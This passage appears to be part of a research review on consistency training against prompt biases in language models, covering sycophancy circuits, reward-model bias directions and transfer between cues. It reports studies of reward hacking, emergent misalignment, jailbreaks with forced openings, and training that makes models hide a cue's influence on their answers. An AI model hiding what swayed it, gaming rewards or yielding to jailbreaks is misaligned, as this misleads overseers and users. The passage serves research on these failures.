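The largest reported transfer, to distracting information, is also the least certain. The share of stable answers rose from 40.6% to 79.7%, but the untrained model's four scores for this cue are almost identical on two different sets of questions, which suggests a copying error. On two other benchmarks, the same measure rose by only 0.3 and 4.3 points.

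Wang and colleagues did not include a control model trained without cues. Their method uses correct answers, and accuracy on uncued questions rose from 77.0% to 84.4%, so some of the improvement may reflect better answers instead of a weaker response to cues. They also compared other methods on the same task, including IRM with cued and uncued prompts as its two environments. The choice of training method made little difference on two of the cues. Under misleading appeals to authority, 74.7% of answers stayed the same with IRM and 72.9% with reinforcement learning, and under distracting information the figures were 78.5% and 79.7%.

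The balance between right and wrong claims in the training data mattered more. When the researchers trained only on wrong claims, the model learned to move away from whatever option the claim supported. After this training, it kept its original answer on 71.2% of questions where the claim was right, down from 90.4%.

### Copied arguments

Chua and colleagues propose that when the prompt contains an argument, the model copies its flawed steps into its own reasoning, whereas other cues pull the model towards an answer directly. This could explain the ratio of 0.89 in GPT-3.5, but it cannot explain why BCT made Gemma and Llama more likely to follow arguments, because those models wrote no reasoning.

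Unlike a user's bare suggestion, an argument looks like evidence, so a model that learns to discount unsupported claims might come to rely more on text that gives reasons. This explanation was also made after the fact, and testing it would require comparing arguments of different quality. In Llama, ordinary further training also increased cue following, so the rise may partly be due to fine-tuning in general.

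Models can learn to resist arguments when trained on them. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, BCT on the argument cue itself reduced the cue's influence in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The weak result in GPT-3.5 is therefore a failure of transfer.

### Matching activations

BCT constrains the words a model writes. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced activation consistency training, which constrains the network's internal state before it begins to answer. To check that this could work, they first recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B on an uncued prompt and copied them into the model as it processed the cued version. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying at a single layer raised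 the rate to 65%.

Activation consistency training teaches the model to produce such activations itself. With h for the trained model's activations and h₀ for the original model's,

loss = average over layers and positions of ‖h(prompt with the cue) − h₀(prompt without the cue)‖²

The average covers only the text after the cue, which both prompts share. Comparing every position made training unstable.

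Irpan and colleagues trained five models not to be swayed by users' suggestions and tested them on new questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer a user suggested.

| Model | Before training | BCT | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
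| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

BCT and activation consistency did about equally well, except on Gemini, where activation consistency had almost no effect. These tests used the same kind of cue as training, so they do not measure transfer. In separate experiments on jailbreaks, BCT was much more effective than activation consistency.

In the same study, training Gemma 3 4B against suggestions with activation consistency brought its activations on cued and uncued prompts closer together, whereas BCT moved them further apart. Both methods made the model less sycophantic. The difference matters for transfer because the bound for unforeseen attacks becomes tighter only if training reduces how far the input changes move the model's features. For BCT, the bound therefore gives no reason to expect transfer unless the movement shrinks in the particular features that determine the answer.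 By this reasoning, activation consistency should transfer better than BCT.

### Matching rates

BCT trains a model to reproduce a response that never mentions the cue. This could teach the model to hide a cue's influence instead of resisting it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* introduced a method that leaves the wording free. The researchers sample many responses to each prompt and compare how often the model chooses the cued option with and without the cue. Let p be the rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it. Each response to the cued prompt earns

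reward = −(p − p₀) · (T − p)

where T is 1 if the response chooses the cued option and 0 otherwise. If the rates are 40% and 5%, choosing the cued option earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and any other answer earns +0.14. Once the rates are equal, every response earns zero.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on arguments for wrong options and tested five held-out cues on much harder questions. BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On held-out cues, the two methods produced similar average reductions in Llama. In GPT-OSS, rate matching produced a clear reduction but BCT did not, mainly because the BCT-trained model became more likely to defend an earlier answer planted in the conversation. This was the only held-out cue that involved an earlier turn.

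BCT also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer, even when that cue was held out of training. In GPT-OSS, training against arguments therefore made the model less likely to mention the influence of other cues without making it more resistant to them on average. Rate matching did not significantly reduce such mentions for any held-out cue.

In another run, the researchers trained on mislabelled examples as well as arguments. The two methods then reduced the effect of the remaining held-out cues by comparable amounts. The second training cue may have helped BCT transfer in GPT-OSS, but this run also had more training data and one fewer held-out cue.

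### Comparing the methods on the same cues

The original studies used different models, data and tests, but Gupta and colleagues trained all the consistency methods on the same questions and the same cue. They also added a method that matches attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of the prompt. The table shows the share of correct answers that a wrong cue overturned.

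| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, held-out average | Llama, trained cue | Llama, held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Activations | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| Attention | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Rates | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Activation consistency transferred better than BCT in Llama but worse in Gemma, so the prediction from the feature bound holds in only one of the two models. Rate matching transferred best in both. Its lead in Gemma mostly reflects the model's tendency to answer D, but its lead in Llama remained after a similar check.

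These results also count against the simplest version of the overlap prediction. The earlier study of cue directions found no significant overlap in a Llama model of similar size, which fits the lack of average transfer from BCT. But three other methods did produce transfer when trained on the same cue in the same Llama model as BCT. The overlap between cues in the original model cannot by itself determine the result, because the training method also affects which parts of the network change. Rate matching updated more of the network's weights than the other methods and needed 256 sampled responses for each question, so its advantage may not come from matching rates.

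Training details can matter as much as the type of consistency. In these experiments, standard BCT also trained the model to predict the prompt text, as it had for GPT-3.5. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma only on the responses, removed the ordinary instructions and raised the learning rate tenfold, BCT transferred to held-out cues better than any other method they tried on that model. They changed all three settings together, so it is unclear which one helped.

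They also wrote down their predictions before each experiment, which makes failed predictions easy to see. They expected BCT to transfer best in Gemma, but it did not. They expected every method to lower the average influence of held-out cues in Llama, but BCT lowered it by only 0.05 percentage points, far less than the margin of error.

All the evidence on held-out cues in this section comes from GPT-3.5 and open models with at most 20 billion parameters, so it may not describe today's leading models. The models tested also had ordinary chat training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* instead fine-tuned open models of up to 70 billion parameters to have a specific fault, then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and activation consistency. When the fault was sycophancy, each method reduced it in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it worse. Consistency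 training had little systematic effect when the fault was a dataset shortcut in restaurant reviews.

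## Whether different biases share one internal mechanism

If different prompt cues act through the same components of the network, and training against one cue weakens those components, then the training should also reduce bias from the other cues. This could explain why some held-out cues had low BRR ratios in GPT-3.5. Experiments on open models give good evidence that cues share components in multiple-choice tests, but it is much less clear whether debiasing weakens those components.

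Transfer requires both claims to hold to a substantial degree. Suppose a share s of a held-out cue's effect passes through the shared components, and training reduces what they contribute under that cue by a fraction r. If the effects add up and nothing else changes, then

effect after training ÷ effect before = 1 − s · r

If s is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the ratio is 0.55. But training might instead block suggestions before they reach the shared components, in which case r is 0 for the held-out cue and the ratio is 1 for any value of s.

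### Heads that respond to several cues

Attention heads move information between positions in a text. Each head gives a weight to every earlier position, combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

Activation patching measures how much of a cue's effect passes through a head. Researchers run the model on a question without the cue and record the head's output at the last position, where the answer begins. They then add the cue and run the model again, replacing the head's output with the recorded one. If the model returns to its original answer, the cue's effect depended on that head's output.

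Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used patching to study four cues: a user's suggestion, a planted earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option and a mislabelled example. They collected questions that a model answered correctly until a cue changed its answer. They ranked attention heads by how many correct answers each one restored, then patched the top eight together on held-out questions. This restored the correct answer on 92% of these questions in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%.

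A set of eight heads could simply contain two for each cue. The researchers therefore chose heads using three of the cues and tested them on the fourth:

| Cue left out when choosing heads | Answers restored, Llama | Answers restored, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 90% | 75% |
| Planted earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Irrelevant fact | 81% | 69% |
| Mislabelled example | 93% | 69% |

Random heads restored 1% to 6% on average. Each figure is based on only 32 to 40 changed answers, but the differences from random heads are far too large to be due to chance.

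The sharing is weaker in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the top eight heads restored 44% of changed answers and the top sixteen restored 58%. No single head is essential. In four of five models, disabling the most important head reduced cue following by at most one percentage point more than disabling a random head.

The role of the shared heads is less clear. Some, which the researchers call readers, attend mainly to the letter of the cued option. Others, called writers, have a large effect on the answer but attend mostly elsewhere. Most of the readers in the three main models restored almost no answers by themselves. The important heads may therefore be ones the model uses to choose answer letters in general, an overlap the researchers consider possible. In that case, two cues could share these heads even if the model processed the cues differently in earlier layers.

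Results outside multiple choice fit this interpretation. On open trivia questions with a user's mistaken belief in the prompt, patching the heads restored 15.6% of changed answers in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 7.1% for the best random set of heads. In Llama the figures were 7.1% and 5.4%. But the heads' effect is not limited to letters. When the cue and the answer used an option's text instead of its letter, patching restored 20% of changed answers in Gemma and 15% in Llama, compared with averages of 4% and under 1% for random heads.

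### Origins before alignment training

The shared heads appear to exist before alignment training, the further training that turns a pretrained base model into an assistant. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's weights that determine what six of the heads attend to and what they write into Tulu-3, an assistant version of Llama. Tulu-3 then followed wrong cues on 81% to 82% of the test prompts, compared with 80% before. They also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues, which was enough to make it follow cues in a chat format. Patching the eight heads found in Llama's own assistant version restored 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

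In the earlier study of cue directions, Gupta and colleagues concluded that alignment training largely shapes susceptibility to cues, because four of five base models hardly ever followed them. The later paper instead explains this result by the chat format, in which most base models rarely answer correctly and so have few correct answers to lose. With plain-text prompts, the base version of Gemma-2-9B followed 71% of wrong cues and the assistant version followed 25%.

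Two other studies also trace much of the behaviour to earlier stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every base model tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, before models learn from human preferences, and found scores at least 92% as high as those after preference training.

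Following bad suggestions is presumably a side effect of what these heads came to do during pretraining. They may help a model use information in its prompt, in which case disabling them would make the model worse at that.

### Forms of sycophancy that come apart

Studies of sycophancy give reasons to doubt that different biases share a single mechanism. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They found a direction for each behaviour by taking the difference between average activations, as in the study of cue directions.

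In Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and true agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout the network.

The researchers then added or subtracted each direction while the model ran, and measured all three behaviours. The table shows average changes across layers.

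| Model | Direction | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 points | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | True agreement | 8.7 points | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 points | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 points | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | True agreement | 7.6 points | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 points | 7.9 |

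Side effects were small in Qwen but larger in Llama. The test could also miss some, because true agreement started at its maximum and could not rise. On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, the direction for false agreement still changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours.

Earlier researchers had used a single direction to change "sycophancy" as a whole. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction learned from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mix. If false agreement lies along (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1), their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so subtracting it reduces both. Debiasing data that mix several behaviours could likewise reduce all of them because the data cover each one, even if the behaviours share no mechanism and no effect transfers between them.

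*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) provides more mixed evidence. The researchers instructed a Gemma-2 model to be agreeable out of warmth, to seek approval through flattery, or to avoid conflict, and tested it in 948 social situations. The resulting texts were hard to tell apart, and a classifier that read them was right 57.8% of the time. A linear classifier that used the model's activations was right every time from layer 14 onwards. When they removed the instructions and relied on the situations to create the pressure, accuracy was still 96.7%.

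However, separable activations are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the prompts differed and a network can carry information about its prompt without using it to choose a response. The abstract describes the attention circuitry as distinct, but in the detailed findings the three modes mostly use the same heads, and only the warmth mode has dedicated ones.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the directions they found for each mode affect the model's behaviour. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards flattery, 86% of the shift towards warmth and 40% of the shift towards conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from runs that already showed the behaviour changed it by less than 7%. The model evidently had other ways to produce the same responses, so a debiasing method that removes one direction may barely change the behaviour.

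The timing of the pressure may also matter. Yao and colleagues found that base models deferred to claims placed before the question but largely kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason. Every later checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did. This suggests that deferring to an earlier claim and abandoning an answer after an objection have different origins, though they may still share components. In the circuit study, patching the readers and writers restored 75% of the answers that Gemma-2-2B abandoned after a challenge and 44% of those that Llama abandoned.

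### Shared heads with separate signals

Patching can show that two cues share a head even when their directions look separate, because a head outputs a list of numbers that can carry several signals. Suppose a head outputs (2, 0) when the prompt contains a suggestion, (0, 2) when it contains a mislabelled example, and (0, 0) when it contains neither. Patching in the no-cue output removes both signals, so the cues appear to share a mechanism. Subtracting only the component along (1, 0) removes the suggestion's signal but not the other, so the mechanisms appear separate. Training that shrinks the head's whole output would weaken both signals, while training that removes only the first number would leave the mislabelled example's signal unchanged.

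Two directions can also have the same effect on the answer even when they overlap little. The directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of only 0.1, but if only the first number affects the answer, subtracting either direction changes the answer by the same amount. The relevant overlap for predicting transfer is in the part of the activations that affects the answer, which an ordinary cosine does not isolate.

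Llama-3.1-8B seems to be a case of this kind. In their study of cue directions, Gupta and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.07 between the directions in this model, and those for a user's suggestion and a planted earlier answer were partly opposed (cosine −0.25). Yet subtracting a different cue's direction still restored 21.9% of changed answers on average, compared with 29.2% for the cue's own direction and 0.8% for a random one. In Qwen the figures were 13.3%, 18.5% and 4.4%.

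Using a different cue's direction was about three quarters as effective as using the cue's own, so the cues have much in common. They are not interchangeable, however, because in every case the researchers tested, the cue's own direction was better at predicting which answers would change than a general direction that combined the other cues.

### Whether debiasing changes the shared heads

None of these studies examined a model's heads after consistency training, so they do not test whether debiasing weakens the shared components. The study of directions leaves controlled fine-tuning to future work. *Many Biases, One Circuit* only suggests that a shared circuit could explain the transfer from consistency training.

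The closest evidence comes from training that made models more susceptible to cues. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after the final reinforcement learning stage of two public training pipelines, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. The effect of cues on the answer's probability rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and in 19 of 20 cases when they separated the results by model and type of cue. One round of training can therefore change the response to many cues in the same direction.

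To find out where this change occurred, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two versions of a model in six middle layers, just below the reader heads. The swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility to users' suggestions. It also worked on two biases they had not used to find the heads, arguments for a wrong option and misleading patterns in solved examples, moving the models 48% to 78% of the way in the three cases where training had made a measurable difference.

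In the control tests on Tulu, some random sets of layers changed susceptibility just as much. The researchers noticed afterwards that those sets included the layer with the main writer head. For each pipeline, they then drew twenty new sets of layers outside the circuit, and all had much smaller effects.

These results suggest that training can change how strongly a model uses the circuit by changing the layers that feed it. Debiasing might change those layers so that the model uses the circuit less, which would weaken the effect of several cues together. But it might instead teach the model to recognise phrases such as "I think the answer is" and block their influence before it reaches the shared heads. Those heads would then respond to a mislabelled example as before.

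Results from Llama-3.1-8B show that shared heads do not guarantee transfer. Its cues share heads more clearly than those of any other model in the study, yet BCT left the average influence of held-out cues unchanged. The three held-out cues included in the head search lost influence, while arguments and black squares gained it. The change for mislabelled examples, one of the three, could be due to chance. This possible split would fit the shared-mechanism argument if arguments and black squares relied on a different mechanism. The attention swaps suggest they do not, because both cues responded to changes in the same middle layers in Tulu, which is built on the same base model.

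Researchers could test whether BCT acts on the shared mechanism by recording the eight heads' outputs before and after training. If the shared-mechanism argument is right, training against suggestions should reduce how much a mislabelled example changes those outputs, and held-out cues with larger reductions should show more transfer. If the outputs change as much as before but the cue affects the model's answers less, the improvement must come from a change elsewhere in the model.

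An alternative explanation for broad transfer is that training makes the model more certain of its answers, which could make it less likely to follow any cue. Gupta and colleagues tested this by raising and lowering confidence directly through the model's activations. In 13 usable settings across four model families, higher confidence went with less cue following in seven settings and more in the other six. Confidence therefore seems a poor explanation for broad transfer, at least when researchers manipulate it this way.

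### Removing bias directions from reward models

Reward models offer a simpler setting for testing whether removing one bias affects another, because researchers can edit the final activations just before the model computes its score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models. For length, they subtracted the average activations on concise correct answers from those on verbose correct answers and scaled the result to length 1. With p for this direction and h for the activations, they replaced h with

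h − (p · h) p

Removing the length direction substantially reduced length bias. One Llama-based model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was verbose. After the removal, these figures were 81.9% and 75.5%. Removing a direction for expressions of uncertainty eliminated the average penalty for phrasing a correct answer tentatively, which had been 22.6 points of accuracy across the five models. Position bias shrank in some models but not in others.

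Sycophancy was harder to remove. On a test of academic knowledge, the same Llama-based model followed a user's wrong suggestion on 50.0% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly, and removing the agreement direction reduced this to 36.2%. But the removal also reduced how often the model accepted a user's correct suggestion on questions it got wrong by itself, from 82.6% to 37.2%. On school mathematics, the model followed wrong suggestions more often after the removal and correct ones much less often. Fein and colleagues conclude that user agreement lies along the same direction as useful information.

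These experiments test transfer only indirectly, because the researchers measured how each removal affected the bias it targeted and general accuracy, but not how it affected the other biases. General accuracy barely changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3% when they removed several directions together. Particular biases could still have changed while this average stayed stable.

The algebra shows what could happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the final activations, with weights w, and a second bias changes those activations by q. Its effect on the reward is

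before removing p: w · q

after removing p: w · q − (w · p)(p · q)

If q is perpendicular to p, removing the first bias doesn't change the second bias's effect. If w · p is 2 and p · q is 0.3, removing the first bias subtracts 0.6 from the second bias's effect. An effect of 1 shrinks to 0.4, an effect of 0.3 reverses to −0.3, and an effect of −1 grows to −1.6. Transfer can therefore be positive or negative at the same degree of overlap, depending on the second bias's original effect.

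A correction can also have side effects when developers use the reward model to train a chat model. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026), a length penalty shortened the chat model's responses as intended but made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The training pressure had shifted from length to another feature the reward model favoured. Lamparth also proves that a successful correction and such a substitution can look identical on every score computed on the test data, even if the tester knows the true reward. Developers can detect the substitution only by testing the responses the chat model produces after training.

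### Attention to cues that are sometimes right

If several cues act through one route, developers might try to weaken that route directly. Gupta and colleagues did this by multiplying the attention weights on the cue by a factor λ in every layer, then rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. For example, if 40% of a head's attention is on the cue and λ is 0.1, the cue's share falls to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.60), or about 6%.

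A test of this scaling on Gemma-2-2B used the cue "I think the answer is X". When the cue named a wrong option, the model chose that option on 84% of questions without scaling, compared with 14% when there was no cue. Scaling with λ at 0.1 lowered the figure to 31%, which removed about three quarters of the cue's effect. But when the cue named the correct option, scaling lowered accuracy from 98% to 67%, compared with 57% when the model could not attend to the cue at all, so it also removed about three quarters of the benefit of correct cues. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, scaling removed 85% of the harm from wrong cues and 60% of the benefit from correct ones.

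The losses are similar because λ is the same whether X is right or wrong. The sentence "I think the answer is B" is worded the same way in both cases, and reducing attention to it removes information before the rest of the network can compare it with the question. Gemma still needs some correction, because it chose the cued option on 71% of questions even when the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong.

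If different biases share one mechanism, weakening it to protect a model from bad suggestions would also make the model less able to use a correct worked example or a relevant fact. A better method would reduce attention to a cue selectively, based on signs of its reliability such as the user's stated expertise or the reasons given.

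## When two biases call for opposite corrections

Debiasing can teach a model to respond in a particular way as well as to ignore part of its input. Irpan and colleagues say consistency training aims for identical behaviour across versions of a prompt, whatever the exact response. But BCT does this by making particular responses more likely, and the model may also give those responses in situations where they are wrong. For example, developers might train a model to stay calm and keep helping when a user repeatedly rejects its answers without giving a reason. Continuing to help would be a mistake if another user kept pressing for help with something harmful. Transfer would then depend on whether the learned response suits the new case, as well as on how similar the two cases are.

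### Matching attention and MLP activity

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training, including BCT and activation consistency training. The other two match the activity of the two components in each layer of a language model: the attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately.

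Attention consistency training compares how a head spreads its attention with and without the cue. If A is the head's set of weights on earlier positions with the cue, and A₀ the set without it, then

attention loss = average over layers, heads and positions of JSD(A, A₀)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and never exceeds log 2. MLP consistency training compares the numbers h inside each MLP:

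MLP loss = average over layers and positions of 1 − cos(h, h₀)

The cosine does not depend on size, so a cue that doubled every number would add no penalty. The researchers kept the MLPs' weights fixed and trained only the attention weights, so attention had to learn to pass the MLPs the same information whether or not the cue was present.

These internal methods need text that appears in both versions of a prompt, so they do not work against forced openings, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. A language model processes text from left to right, so those words cannot change its activations on the prompt before them. The activations there already match in both versions, which leaves the model nothing to learn. BCT acts on the reply itself, and it eliminated the extra compliance from forced openings in both models tested.

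### Training against one failure and testing others

Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B against one failure at a time and tested it on four failures. To measure frustration, they had another model score the negative emotion in Gemma's replies from 0 to 10 as a user rejected 20 answers in a row. For forced openings, the table gives the increase in compliance with harmful requests. Lower is better in every column, as the paper labels them.

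| Trained against | Sycophancy (BRR ratio) | Compliance with harmful requests | Frustration | Forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLP consistency) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Repeated rejection (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 (disputed) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks lowered the sycophancy ratio to 0.42, although the training prompts contained no user suggestions. Gautam and colleagues propose that sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks both come from a confident but misleading context, and that the model learned not to follow it. But the training did not reduce compliance with harmful requests, its target, so it is unclear what the model learned. The ratio is also uncertain. The paper's separate results for sycophancy training give a BRR of 0.04. The untrained model's BRR was 0.27,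 so the ratio would be about 0.15, and the ratio column may mix the two measures. If 0.42 is also a BRR, sycophancy increased.

The paper describes the 0.87 in the bottom row in two incompatible ways. The main text calls it the rate of compliance with harmful requests, up from 0.49, and attributes the rise to training the model to keep engaging under pressure. An appendix gives the same two numbers, for the same training, as the share of harmful requests that the model refused, which would make the training a success. The appendix is more likely to be right, because its refusal rates of 0.34 to 0.39 for the three internal methods match the introduction's statement that those methods made refusals rarer. This result is therefore poor evidence of negative transfer.

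The rise in frustration after sycophancy training is easier to trust but may have nothing to do with sycophancy. MLP consistency training on repeated rejection itself raised frustration to 5.87, almost the same level as after sycophancy training, so the method seems to raise frustration whichever failure it targets. The table also lacks a control trained on ordinary instructions. In the appendix, such a control lowered frustration from 4.50 to 3.20 and raised refusals from 0.49 to 0.65. With one model and three training conditions, the table can show that transfer sometimes occurs but not how often.

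Other tests of the model trained to stay calm give better evidence of a learned response. Its susceptibility to arguments for a wrong option rose by 14.4 points, while its average BRR across eight kinds of cue rose only from 30.9% to 33.0%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to engage politely with other views, which is a good response to a rejection without reasons but a bad one to a misleading argument.

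Another test put biographical facts about someone notorious for violence in the prompt, which can lead a model to adopt that person's outlook. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values. Calm training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. In the second case the control's score also fell, to 67.8, so about a third of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. The researchers think the later position made the facts look like an instruction to play a role, which the cooperative model followed.

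### Different methods, different corrections

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether the four methods change a model in the same way. They trained copies of the smaller Gemma-3-4B to resist users' suggestions and measured how each method changed the average activations on 300 prompts. In a middle layer, the average cosine between the changes from the three internal methods was about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. BCT's change was nearly perpendicular to theirs, and in a later layer it pointed partly the opposite way, with cosines of −0.22 to −0.45. Copying a single layer's activations from a model trained with activation consistency into the original model fixed 78% of the answers that the original got wrong and the trained model got right.

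If two methods vary the same cue but produce different corrections, knowing which cue the training data varied is not enough to predict transfer. But BCT hardly worked on Gemma-3-4B, lowering the BRR only from 0.44 to 0.42, so its separate direction may reflect a failure to learn the correction at all. Directions measured in this model also cannot explain the transfer results, which came from a larger model.

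### When the model supplies its own bad example

Consistency training takes its reference responses from the model being trained, so it may reinforce a fault the model already has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested this on 108 models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave. Some engaged in reward hacking, meaning they exploited flaws in how a task was scored. Others showed emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as risky financial advice. A third group agreed with users' wrong arithmetic, and a fourth judged restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambience.

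Besides BCT and activation consistency, the researchers tried five methods that train a model on a selected or revised set of its own answers to new prompts. One method keeps the answer the model is most confident in, and another asks the model to improve its own draft. The table shows changes in the rate of each fault, in percentage points.

| Fault | Runs in which it shrank, all methods | Average change, five answer-writing methods | Activation consistency | BCT |
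|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Shortcut in reviews | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The paper calls a method non-neutral for a fault if it changes the fault's rate by more than a chosen threshold in either direction. With a threshold of 5 points, for every fault except the shortcut, at least one of the five answer-writing methods was non-neutral. These methods had almost no effect on the shortcut, as coverage would predict, because the training did not vary mentions of ambience independently of sentiment. Activation consistency and BCT were less neutral on average, but the direction of their effects varied too much between runs to be clearly different from chance.

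The large reductions in the last two columns may partly reflect lost ability. Models trained with activation consistency averaged 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, and those trained with BCT averaged 26%. The other methods averaged about 52%. A model that scores close to chance may be too weak to exploit a scoring flaw. It may also be too weak to correct a user's arithmetic, which could help explain the rise in sycophancy.

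The paper gives a different explanation for why BCT increased sycophancy here but reduced it in the models of Irpan and colleagues. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary chat models, whose uncued answers were mostly sound, whereas the deliberately sycophantic models here often gave bad reference answers. Ordinary assistant training seems to protect against this increase. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models and lowered it by 0.2 points in their assistant versions.

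### Choosing answers by score

The paper also proves when choosing among a model's own answers makes a fault worse. Suppose a method draws k independent answers to a prompt, gives each a score and keeps the highest. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is bad. Then

if η(s) never falls as s rises: P(chosen answer is bad) ≥ P(random answer is bad)

and choosing among more answers never lowers the left-hand side. If η(s) never rises with s, both conclusions reverse.

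To see why, let F(t) be the probability that one answer scores at most t. The highest of k scores is at most t only if all of them are, which has probability F(t)ᵏ. This is no larger than F(t), so the highest score tends to be above a typical score. Given its score, the chosen answer's chance of being bad, η, does not depend on how many answers it beat. The chance of a bad choice is therefore the average of η over the highest score, and for a random answer it is the average over a single score. If η never falls as the score rises, the first average is at least as large.

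For example, suppose half of all answers score high and half score low, and that 40% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones are bad. A random answer is bad 30% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers scores high unless all three score low (probability 1/8), so it is bad (7/8 × 40%) + (1/8 × 20%) = 37.5% of the time. If 30% of answers were bad at both scores, choosing the highest-scoring one would leave the rate at 30%.

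In the experiments, η was usually almost flat, with the share of bad answers varying by less than 10 points across the range of scores. When η is this flat, the theorem predicts that selection should have little effect, yet the faults changed substantially. When models scored their own answers, training on one unselected answer per prompt reduced reward hacking more than choosing among several did, and choosing among eight gave no reduction. The paper therefore attributes most of the effects to a change in the distribution of training answers. Answers produced for training differ in style and content from what the model usually writes, regardless of which ones the method keeps.

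Sycophancy is the exception. On average, training on the model's single most likely answer lowered it by 0.7 points, while choosing the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 and revising a draft raised it by 7.8. The paper concludes that selection and revision cause the increase, although its theorem covers only selection. It also suggests that making a model more consistent could strengthen a fault that is already stable and remove one that is erratic. Two sizes of Llama wrote much more varied answers in the reward hacking tests than in the sycophancy tests, where the answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement.

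### Resisting users and resisting evidence

Over-correction occurs when a model trained to resist misleading input also resists good input. How much this lowers accuracy depends on how often the input is right. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on its own and adopts a user's suggestion half the time when the two disagree. Suppose also that the user is equally likely to be right whether the model is right or wrong. The table gives the model's accuracy.

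| Share of suggestions that are right | Follows half of conflicting suggestions | Ignores all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 42.5% | 60% |
| 0% | 30% | 60% |

In the first row, the model gains 16 correct answers per 100 questions from good suggestions and loses 6 to bad ones. Ignoring every suggestion removes both effects and lowers accuracy by 10 points. The two effects cancel when the user is as accurate as the model, so following suggestions can lower accuracy even when most of them are right. The 25% row matches BCT's random suggestions on four-option questions. The last row matches a test with only wrong suggestions, where ignoring them doubles accuracy.

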